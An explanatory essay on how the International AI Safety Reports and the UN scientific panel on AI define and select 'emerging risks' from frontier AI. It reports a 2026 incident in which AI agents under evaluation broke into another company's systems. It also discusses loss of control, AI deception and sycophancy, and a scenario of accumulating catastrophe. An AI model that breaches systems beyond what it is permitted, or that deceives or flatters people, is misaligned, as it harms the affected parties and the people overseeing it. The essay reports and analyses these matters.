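# Emerging risks from frontier AI: how international scientific assessments define them, choose them and weigh the evidence

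## What "emerging risk" means, and why AI is assessed this way

An emerging risk is, roughly, a danger that people have begun to notice but do not yet understand well. Food-safety authorities and insurers were using the term by 2007, and it has since taken on a more specific meaning in the assessment of artificial intelligence (AI). The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026; the 2026 Report), published in February 2026, uses it for "risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities". The 2026 Report covers only such risks, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the first edition of January 2025 (the 2025 Report) covered.

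### General-purpose AI and its frontier

Narrow AI is software for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess, ranking search results or telling one species of animal from another. General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as summarising an article, writing computer code and producing a picture, all with the same system.

Bengio and colleagues count chatbots, video generators, systems that steer robots, and programs such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI. They include AlphaFold 3, which many people would have called narrow, because researchers can adapt a model trained on protein structure to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides. "General-purpose" is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how general a system must be to qualify.

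A general-purpose AI system can go wrong in more ways than a system built for one task. Developers can list most of the ways a chess program might go wrong, but they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose system, let alone test it. Abilities that make the system useful are often dangerous too; for example, a system that writes working software can also help to write malware.

An AI model is the computer program at the core of an AI system. It takes in a text or an image and produces an output. The system is one or more models together with whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks certain answers. If one company offers a model behind a strict filter and another builds the same model into a product without one, the two products carry different risks. Some systems are agents, which use tools, create files and act on the Web to pursue a goal, with little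 or no human oversight.

The frontier is the level of capability that the most advanced general-purpose AI has reached at a given time. It can advance while a report on it is being written. Work on the text of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) ended on 5 December 2024. Before the Report appeared the following month, OpenAI released early test results for o3, a new model that beat all earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio, who chaired the Report, added a note at the front saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on one reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

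Which risks count as "at the frontier" therefore depends on when the assessment is made. Between the two Reports, the length of programming task that agents could reliably complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need, rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. Capabilities that were at the frontier in the first edition were ordinary by the second, but people could still use them to do harm.

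### Hazard, exposure, risk and harm

Risk assessors distinguish between hazard, exposure, risk and harm, though everyday speech often doesn't. If a raw chicken carries *Salmonella*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, the bacterium is the hazard, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2010) defines as a source of potential harm. Exposure is how much of the bacterium gets into a person, and how often. It is close to nil if the cook roasts the bird through, but may be high if the raw juices drip onto a salad. The risk is the probability that someone falls ill combined with how severe the illness would be. The harm is the illness itself, once someone has it. Risk also depends on susceptibility, since a dose that barely affects a healthy adult may put a frail one in hospital.

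Identifying a hazard is only the first step in assessing a risk. EFSA's *hazard identification* page describes this step as establishing that something could cause harm, before considering how likely that is. For example, a laboratory can find *Salmonella* on a chicken without knowing how the cook will handle it.

Bengio and colleagues define risk in nearly the same way, as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Their definition of hazard is a little broader, covering any event or activity that could cause harm. Their glossary has no entry for exposure in the food-safety sense (the entry for "AI exposure" is about how far AI could affect a job), and it is easy to overlook. For example, a test showing that a model gives accurate laboratory instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen is evidence of a hazard. The size of the risk also depends on how many people would want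 to misuse the instructions, whether the model's safeguards would stop them, and whether they could get the materials and make the procedure work. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back.

### Emerging risk before AI

European law gave EFSA the job of identifying emerging risks in food and animal feed in 2002, and the authority's Scientific Committee settled on a definition in 2007. Under that definition, which EFSA's *Emerging risks and horizon scanning* still uses, a risk is emerging if it comes either from a newly identified hazard to which significant exposure may occur, or from a known hazard to which exposure or susceptibility has unexpectedly appeared or grown.

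Wageningen University & Research's *Emerging Risks and Case Studies* gives food examples of both. The dye Sudan Red began appearing in products that had not contained it before. Acrylamide was already in food, but became a risk because consumers' exposure to it rose so much. *Salmonella*, a very familiar hazard, is listed there as a "re-emerging" risk.

EFSA's exposure requirement limits what counts as an emerging risk. A toxin that nobody eats or can be expected to eat does not qualify, however poisonous it is. In 2024, EFSA collected 65 emerging issues, examined 38 of them further and identified seven as emerging risks.

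The second classic definition comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which advises governments and companies on handling risk. Its *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) define emerging risks as "new risks or familiar risks that become apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions". Such risks can come from new products whose effects science cannot yet describe, and the guidelines give nanotechnology and synthetic biology as examples. They can also arise when familiar systems, such as energy grids and communications networks, become so interdependent that a small failure can spread in unexpected ways. Even a technology that has not changed can pose an emerging risk if its infrastructure ages or the people running it grow complacent.

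Both definitions let a known hazard count as emerging, even though "emerging" sounds like a synonym for "new". Fraud is old, but a fraudster who can convincingly imitate a relative's voice is committing it in unfamiliar conditions, so IRGC's wording covers the case. The 2026 Report covers it too, stating that some of its emerging risks are already causing documented harms, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

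The definitions use different tests, though. EFSA looks for a change in the hazard, in exposure to it or in people's susceptibility. IRGC looks at whether the risk or its conditions are unfamiliar, which depends on what people know. The 2026 Report uses the level of AI capability at which the risk arises. A risk can therefore meet one test and fail another. Suppose employers began using a hiring program with a well-known bias on ten times as many applicants. Exposure to a known hazard would have jumped, which would make it an emerging risk by the logic of EFSA's definition, although that definition was written for health and applies only loosely here. The same risk could fail the 2026 Report's test, because the program need not be anywhere near the frontier.

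IRGC also acknowledges that its category has no sharp boundary. It describes a continuum along which emerging risks gradually become familiar as people gather information and learn to manage them. Some fade without ever materialising. Familiarity varies between risk managers, so a danger that one handles routinely may baffle another who has never encountered it.

In the same guidelines, IRGC warns that concentrating on likelihood or impact at an early stage can mislead, because the uncertainty is too great for the usual methods of projecting frequencies and losses. This matters for AI assessments because both EFSA and the 2026 Report define risk in terms of likelihood and severity. An emerging risk is thus one for which these two quantities are hard to estimate. IRGC concedes, however, that organisations cannot decide which dangers to look at first without assuming some form of likelihood.

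### What an international scientific assessment does

Governments often deal with this kind of uncertainty by asking a group of experts to establish what is known. In an international scientific assessment, experts from many countries read the published research on a question, judge how strong it is, and write a synthesis for governments. They do not run new experiments or recommend policy. An assessment can describe how well a safeguard performs and where the evidence runs out, but it does not advise governments on whether to make the safeguard compulsory.

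The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly established a separate body of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Bengio and colleagues write that their Report aims to complement assessments of AI's broader effects, and they name the UN Panel as one of these.

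Governments that made nominations could not veto the content of the 2026 Report. Its writers had full discretion, and it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it or of any individual contributor. The argument for leaving out recommendations is that countries want different things. Officials who disagree about how much risk is worth accepting can still use the same account of the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues present this shared account as much of the Report's value. Whether policy should wait for such evidence is a separate and more heated debate.

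Bengio and the other contributors chose general-purpose AI as the subject of the first edition because it had advanced particularly rapidly in recent years and because its risks were less studied and less well understood than those of other AI. The second edition narrowed the subject further, to the part of this field where the contributors judged careful analysis would be most useful.

### The evidence dilemma

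Bengio and colleagues explain this narrower focus by what they call the evidence dilemma. General-purpose AI gains capabilities quickly, while evidence about its effects on society is slow to collect and difficult to assess. Policymakers who act early may get stuck with measures that prove ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Bengio and colleagues say they concentrate on emerging risks because the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest.

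In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the sociologist David Collingridge gave a well-known early account of this problem. He argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know the effects are coming and can still change the technology. Often one or both of these conditions are not met. As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

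*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later discussion of the dilemma, says that a technology becomes harder to change because people and institutions adjust their behavior to it, and some of them acquire an interest in its continuing. For example, a city that has built its suburbs around the car cannot easily move away from cars. With AI, the opportunity to change course can disappear much faster. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, and once others have downloaded them, the developer cannot recall the model.

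The two dilemmas are similar, but Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched, while the 2026 Report's summary is concerned with early policy becoming entrenched. Together they make the position seem worse than either does alone, since a government can end up with both a technology it can no longer change and a rule it can no longer easily repeal. Legal scholars add the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after its makers had deployed it widely.

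Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, he favoured forms of control that adapt as evidence comes in, and the dilemma is a product of human decisions and institutions, which people can change. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out. One is to keep regulation flexible enough to revise quickly. The other is to try to predict, as early as possible, the different futures a technology might bring about. It gives the example of social credit systems that would monitor every citizen in real time and assign scores. The European Union considered banning them before any government could run one, so the debate had to rely on speculation about what they would do.

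An international assessment can help with either approach, because both need someone to keep track of what is known. However, it contributes only knowledge. If it works, governments learn about a danger sooner, perhaps while the technology is still easy to change. How long the technology stays easy to change depends on other people's decisions, including a developer's decision to publish a model's weights.

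## How the reports have drawn the boundary since 2023

The idea that some risks belong to the "frontier" of AI goes back to the summit that gave rise to the International AI Safety Report. The series' 2024 and 2025 publications covered risks of general-purpose AI whether or not they arose at the frontier. The 2026 Report was the first to use the frontier as the criterion for including a risk.

### Two lists at Bletchley Park

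Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government, as host, published their joint text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

The governments set out two lists of concerns. One follows a passage about AI already used in daily life, in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice. It includes human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection, to which they add the danger of deceptive content. They call all of these issues "critically important".

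The other list is about the most advanced systems. The governments write that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". They mean deliberate misuse and systems that escape human control because they do not do what people intended. They are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they think the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

The governments treat both lists as urgent without ranking one above the other. They affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing the everyday concerns, and they say it is especially urgent to better understand the frontier risks and how to address them, because the pace of change in AI is rapid and uncertain and investment is accelerating. They also attribute the risks partly to capabilities that nobody fully understands and that are therefore hard to predict. A scientific report was an obvious response to this lack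 of understanding, and the governments put building a shared, evidence-based understanding of AI safety risks on their agenda.

The two lists overlap a little, since the first includes deceptive content and the second mentions frontier systems that amplify disinformation. Besides general-purpose AI, the Bletchley Declaration's definition of the frontier includes "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. A program that could only design toxic molecules might therefore have qualified.

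*Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, an early response from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, questions how separate the lists are. It already uses the phrase "emerging risks of frontier AI". It argues that problems of fairness, privacy and explainability will affect frontier systems as well as a huge range of systems already in use, many of which affect vulnerable communities. It warns that attention to the frontier must not detract from work on "these concrete harms". On this view, an assessment that looks only at the most advanced systems would still encounter these problems.

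### The 2024 and 2025 reports: one kind of AI, many kinds of risk

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report. An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul, and the full edition followed in January 2025. Both covered only general-purpose AI.

This excluded narrow AI, including the dangerous single-purpose tools that the governments had counted as part of the frontier. It also brought in many of the everyday concerns, because the type of technology now determined what was covered. A chatbot that gives women worse career advice and one that helps someone make a toxin are both general-purpose AI, so both problems were included. A credit-scoring program that discriminates against women was not, because it performs only one task.

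Bengio and the other contributors justified their choice of general-purpose AI by saying that it is progressing rapidly and that its risks have been little studied. These reasons apply to the technology as a whole, so neither is a reason to cover loss of control but leave out privacy. The 2025 Report covers both.

Like the 2026 Report after it, the 2025 Report concentrates on "the most advanced general-purpose AI systems at the time of writing", along with future systems that might be more capable. It covers a wide range of risks from those systems. It also adds subjects to those in the interim version, such as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. But it does not aim to assess every effect of AI on society, and it leaves out most of AI's benefits.

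### Why the 2026 Report narrowed the subject

In his foreword to the second edition, Bengio writes that the scope was narrowed "following extensive consultation" to emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues argue that rigorous analysis "can be especially valuable" for frontier risks because uncertainty about them is high, and that a narrower Report can complement other efforts that consider AI's broader effects, such as the UN Panel. They also cite precedent, quoting the Bletchley sentence about the frontier and noting that the governments had recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader concerns.

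The 2026 Report returns to the 2023 focus on the frontier but keeps the earlier editions' restriction to general-purpose AI. It therefore excludes general-purpose AI that is not at the frontier, as well as some narrow AI that the governments at Bletchley counted as frontier AI.

The argument from uncertainty is about where analysis is most useful. It implies only that a group of experts reviewing the research may add less by going over bias or environmental damage again. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that these harms are less serious than a cyberattack, but a reader who sees the word "safety" in the title and no chapter on bias could easily conclude that they are.

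The other argument depended on work that the UN Panel had not yet done. Bengio and colleagues drew on research published before December 2025. The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the month the Report came out, and they first met in March. When Bengio and colleagues left the broader effects of AI to the Panel, it had a mandate but no members or findings.

### What was kept, dropped and added

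The contents pages of the two editions show the effect of the narrowing. Both group risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks here are those that come from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The EU's AI Act uses the same term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models.

| Category | Section in the 2025 Report | Section in the 2026 Report | Change |
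|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Kept, new title |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Kept, new title |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Kept, new title |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Kept, new title |
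| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Kept, new title |
| Malfunctions | Bias | None | Dropped |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Kept |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | Kept, new title |
| Systemic risks | Global AI R&D divide | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | None | Dropped |
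| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Risks of copyright infringement | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | None | Risks to human autonomy | Added |
| Outside the three categories | Impact of open-weight models on AI risks | Open-weight models | Moved to the chapter on risk management |

Six of the 13 sections on particular risks in the 2025 Report have no successor. They took up about 38 of its 87 pages on particular risks, including 11 on the environment.

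In a footnote on the narrower scope, Bengio and colleagues name four of the six as examples. They do not mention the global AI R&D divide or market concentration. The divide is the gap between the few countries that can develop advanced AI and the many that cannot. Market concentration creates the danger that a fault in one dominant company's product affects everyone who relies on it.

The cuts removed five of the six sections on systemic risks and none of those on malicious use. Half of the 2026 Report's risk sections now cover malicious use, so it looks more like a security assessment than its predecessor did, even though the Report describes the change in terms of uncertainty.

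However, the contributors did not limit emerging risks to catastrophes and crimes, since they added a section on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. They also discuss "AI companions", apps that people talk to as they might to a friend. These apps now have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with others. Such broad effects on society are closer in character to the subjects that were removed than to a cyberattack.

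### Traces of the dropped subjects

Some of the dropped material still appears elsewhere in the 2026 Report, often for a different purpose. The report notes that AI systems perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, which is a form of bias, but presents this as a limit on what the systems can do. It mentions energy as something that could slow AI progress, whereas the 2025 Report had a full section on damage to the environment.

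The gap between countries is still in the report in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A reader can infer from these figures that few countries will build such systems, but no section assesses what the other countries could lose.

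The 2026 edition still treats part of the privacy problem as a harm in its own right, listing under criminal activity fake sexual images made without the subject's consent. The 2025 Report's chapter on managing risks also had a section on technical methods for protecting privacy, but the table of contents of the 2026 edition lists no equivalent.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, writes in another foreword that the second edition reviews "concentration of power" among AI's wider impacts, but no section has that title. Searching the 2026 Report for "bias" can also mislead readers looking for the missing subject of unfair treatment of one group, because the word appears in "automation bias", the tendency of people to trust a machine's output without checking it.

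### The UN Panel's wider mandate

The General Assembly created the UN Panel through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the Panel must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up as a forum for all UN member states. It may also publish shorter thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. Like the International AI Safety Report, the Panel synthesises existing research and does not prescribe policy.

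The Panel's subject is wider in most respects. It has to weigh benefits as well as risks, and its mandate does not restrict it to general-purpose or frontier AI. The main exclusion is military. The resolution confines the Panel's activities to "the non-military domain", so it does not address lethal autonomous weapons. Some other risks are only partly within its mandate. For example, the Panel lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors among the questions that need more evidence, but regards the same technologies as outside its mandate where they concern the military.

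At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the Panel's 40 members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore chairs the Report, which narrowed its scope, and co-chairs the body that the Report named as covering broader concerns. The Panel also includes Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both senior advisers to the 2026 Report, Hoda Heidari, who helped write the 2025 edition, and Balaraman Ravindran, whom India nominated to advise on it. They are a small minority of the Panel, but their presence means that agreement between the two bodies is not agreement between entirely separate groups. The shared members probably also help each body know what the other is leaving out.

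### Frontier risks among the others

The Panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, less than four months after that meeting and a few days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. In this preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sets out its findings in seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications, meaning science, health, education and agriculture
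- economic implications
- security, systems and environmental implications
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The members say they aim to cover only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. They focus on general-purpose systems but also discuss narrow AI, such as a system that has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They describe their subject as AI's "emerging opportunities and risks". They use "emerging" in its ordinary sense, without reference to the frontier, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which boundary is in use.

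None of the UN Panel's seven domains is reserved for frontier risks. The one on security lists bias, deception by AI systems, sycophancy (agreeing with users and flattering them whether or not they are right) and loss of control as prominent examples of AI behaving in ways that diverge from human goals. It also covers energy and water use and electronic waste. The 2026 Report, by contrast, kept loss of control but dropped its section on bias.

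Mental health receives attention that a strict frontier test would hardly have allowed. The Panel links sycophantic chatbots to severe incidents, including deaths, and recounts testimony to the US Congress by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after intense conversations with one. It reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, though evidence that they are safe lags far behind their use. The 2026 Report's section on autonomy overlaps with some of this but emphasizes loneliness and weaker critical thinking.

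The Panel cites an estimate that people have made sexualised fakes from images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South. Some of the tools for this are ordinary apps, and the harm does not require the most capable model available.

Language illustrates why the Panel did not separate frontier risks from inequality. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers optimise their models for a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such an error is unfair to Tigrinya speakers and could kill a patient. The Panel also reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. If so, how well a safeguard prevents misuse depends partly on the language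 of the request, and testing it only in English would overestimate its strength.

The Panel's executive summary separates risks mainly by time. It first covers harms that people have already documented, such as child abuse images, deaths linked to chatbots, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. A passage that begins "Looking ahead" then covers what could become catastrophic, including misuse by novices and the lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. Cyberattacks appear in both parts, as documented events and as a danger that may grow.

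### How well the Panel fills the gap

The Panel's report clearly covers five of the six subjects that lost their sections in 2026. Its main findings include the concentration of AI development and the divide between countries. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and institutions in China 35, compared with 13 for the rest of the world. At several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI, a single company holds at least 80% of the global market. The Panel treats privacy and discrimination as matters of human rights. This gives them a legal basis they lacked in the 2025 Report, which classed privacy as a systemic risk and discrimination as a malfunction.

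The environment, which took up 11 pages of the 2025 Report, now gets little more than a paragraph in one domain and another among the gaps in the evidence, where the Panel notes that there are no standard ways to measure AI's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal. Copyright gets the least space. The Panel mentions it twice in passing, first as something that private investors would like the law to clarify, and then in a list of questions that may deserve deeper study.

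The Panel wrote its preliminary report in under four months and calls it the beginning of its work. It was unlikely to match the 2025 Report, which 96 experts had produced by January 2025, on every subject. For now, a government official who wants a detailed international account of AI and copyright still has to use the 2025 Report, even though work on its text ended in December 2024.

Bengio and colleagues left the broader concerns to other bodies, but the Panel also covers frontier AI. It discusses cyberattacks, loss of control and unreliable safety tests at some length, often citing the 2026 Report, from which it also takes the evidence dilemma. The wider assessment therefore draws on the narrower one's findings and places them next to those on children or languages.

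### The Panel's first thematic brief

In July the Panel listed subjects for planned briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. Its first brief, published on 21 September 2026, was a study of loss of control, which was not on the list. The Panel wrote it in response to an incident that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

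The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions researchers had warned about came together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a goal that people did not intend, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to take the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

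The Panel and the 2026 Report define loss of control slightly differently. For the Panel, it means that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. In the 2026 Report, published in February, Bengio and colleagues used a narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. An incident that people eventually stop could meet the Panel's definition but not the Report's. The February judgement and the Panel's September brief can therefore both be right, even without any progress in AI during the seven months between them.

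On the day the brief came out, members of the Panel also spoke about how people discuss such risks, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Ressa complained that AI risk had long been treated as either existential or unimportant. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. The 2026 Report's category of emerging risks includes both kinds of claim, so readers cannot tell from the label which kind they are reading.

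The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the second Global Dialogue, which the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page lists for May 2027 in New York. By then the Panel will have had more than a year to work on the subjects the 2026 Report left out.

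## Does the boundary hold?

The UN Panel can take over the International AI Safety Report's broader subjects only if people can tell which risks fall on each side of the boundary. The 2026 definition sets that boundary at the frontier of AI capabilities, but the 2026 Report covers some harms that people can cause with cheap software and omits one that tends to grow with each generation of frontier models.

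### Three criteria, and one that is missing

Bengio and colleagues rely on three criteria, but only the frontier criterion, that the risk arises from the most advanced capabilities, is in their definition. The uncertainty criterion comes from their reason for focusing on those capabilities, which is that the evidence dilemma is most acute "where scientific understanding is thinnest". The coverage criterion comes from their aim of complementing other assessments, which gives them less reason to include a subject that others are studying.

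A risk can meet one criterion and fail another. It may arise at the frontier but be well understood, or be poorly understood but have nothing to do with the frontier. The Report's statement of scope contains no rule for such cases.

A risk can count as emerging even if it has already harmed people. Bengio and colleagues write that some of their emerging risks have caused documented harm, and that there is now "robust empirical evidence" on AI-generated media and cybersecurity. This is hard to reconcile with a focus on the least understood risks, unless knowing that a harm occurs is different from knowing how often it occurs and how bad it is. For example, incident databases contain many cases of AI-assisted fraud, but nobody has good figures on how common it is. However, many AI harms are uncertain in this looser sense, including some that the Report leaves out.

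"Arises at the frontier" is ambiguous too. On a strict reading, only the most capable models can cause the harm. A risk would then drop off the list just as more people became able to cause the harm, because capabilities at the frontier one year are usually available in cheaper models soon afterwards. On a looser reading, the harm gets worse as the most capable models improve. This fits the contents of the 2026 Report better, but it also includes a great many risks.

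### Ten risks compared

The table applies the looser reading to six risks that the 2026 Report covers and four that it leaves out. The coverage column refers to the UN Panel's preliminary report of July 2026. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Risk | Grows with frontier capability? | Poorly understood? | Covered by the UN Panel? | In the 2026 Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual sexual imagery | Slightly; cheap tools are enough | Partly; the harm is clear, its frequency is not | Yes | Yes |
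| Cyberattack | Yes | Partly; attackers use AI, but its effect on the number of attacks is unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labour market | Yes, but adoption matters too | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human autonomy | Slightly; companion apps need not use the best models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Slightly; narrow systems discriminate too | Partly; well documented in earlier systems | Yes | No |
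| Privacy | Partly; earlier models also leaked personal data | Partly | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Partly | Partly; many of the open questions are legal | Barely | No |
| Environment | Yes, through computing power | Yes; no standard way to measure it | Briefly | No |

None of the three criteria separates the six risks from the four. Biological weapons and loss of control clearly meet the frontier and uncertainty criteria, but so does environmental damage. The coverage criterion hardly separates the risks, since the Panel discusses nearly all of them. Applied strictly, it would favour copyright, which the 2026 Report leaves out.

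### Deepfakes are in and data centres are out

Many tools for making sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people) are free or cheap and need no technical skill. The best argument for including these deepfakes is that image generators keep improving. Bengio and colleagues show the pictures that four generators, released between March 2022 and November 2025, made from the same description of a person giving a talk in a university meeting room. The newest picture is far more realistic than the oldest.

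Realism matters less for fake sexual images than for a scam in which someone has to believe that a relative is on the phone. A girl suffers when her classmates pass around a fake nude of her, even if all of them know that an app made it. Bengio and colleagues point out that child sexual abuse material is harmful even when people correctly identify it as AI-generated. Deepfakes may well belong in a report on AI safety, but frontier capabilities are only a small part of the reason.

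Environmental damage has nearly the opposite profile. Bengio and colleagues estimate that, at current growth rates, the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of American homes. They use this estimate to assess whether an electricity shortage could hold AI back, and conclude that it probably won't before the end of the decade. The estimate is also directly relevant to how much AI might damage the environment, which the 2026 Report does not assess.

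Leaving the environment out is defensible, because the definition concerns *capabilities* and electricity is an input. A training run that produced a useless model would use as much power as a successful one, whereas a cyberattack depends on what the model can do. The same distinction covers much of the copyright debate, which is about whether developers may train models on other people's work.

The 2026 Report does not cover bias. It has a section on reliability, which deals with invented facts and misleading advice, but none on unequal treatment. A model that gives women worse medical advice than men has malfunctioned, just as one that invents a court case has. Frontier capability doesn't explain why the report covers one kind of malfunction and leaves out the other.

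The definition therefore fits biological weapons and loss of control well, and cyberattacks fairly well. For the other subjects, the contents page shows what the contributors meant by "emerging risk" better than the definition does. Bengio and colleagues caution that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely or severe.

### Is safety a technical matter?

One objection to a boundary based on capability predates the Report. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science* before the Bletchley summit, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, criticised how governments were setting priorities for AI safety research. The UK had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not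 answer critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

Lazar describes such an approach in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. It places the risks of AI as a technical system within the broader systems of people and institutions it belongs to. For example, the damage from a model that writes convincing phishing emails depends partly on the model, but also on how banks check unusual transfers and whether victims dare to report the fraud.

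Studying frontier risks does not rule this out. When Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control, they consider how critical a system's surroundings are, what resources it can reach and which actions it has permission to take, as well as what it is capable of. They also devote a section to making society more resilient. Nelson was a senior adviser to the 2026 Report, which suggests that her approach was considered, though it doesn't mean that she endorses the report's scope.

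Part of the objection is still valid. The assessments consider social conditions once a risk is on the list, but they select risks by frontier capability. Suppose a welfare office uses a mediocre model to reject claims and gives people no way to appeal. The harm comes mostly from the office, and a better model might reduce it. An assessment organised around the frontier could easily miss this harm.

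Some people think that "safety" already covers too much. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, who calls it absurd to use one term both for preventing a threat to human civilisation and for deciding how diverse the people in AI-generated pictures should be. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues instead that people should judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, without drawing arbitrary distinctions. Neither view settles what a single report should contain, because very different harms may fit in one report and a worthwhile subject may be better covered elsewhere.

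### When ordinary harms add up

A more radical objection is that everyday harms and catastrophic ones are not really separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. On the "decisive" route, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically because a superintelligent system has escaped control. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until something triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

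The accumulative route depends on connections between systems. A fault in one system spreads to others that rely on it, as a small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. Faults from different sources then amplify each other. Each round of amplification leaves society less able to correct itself, and past some threshold a modest shock is enough to bring down the whole system.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. By 2040 in the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents, and already unstable markets crash.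 People who have learned to distrust what they see and hear cannot cooperate to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

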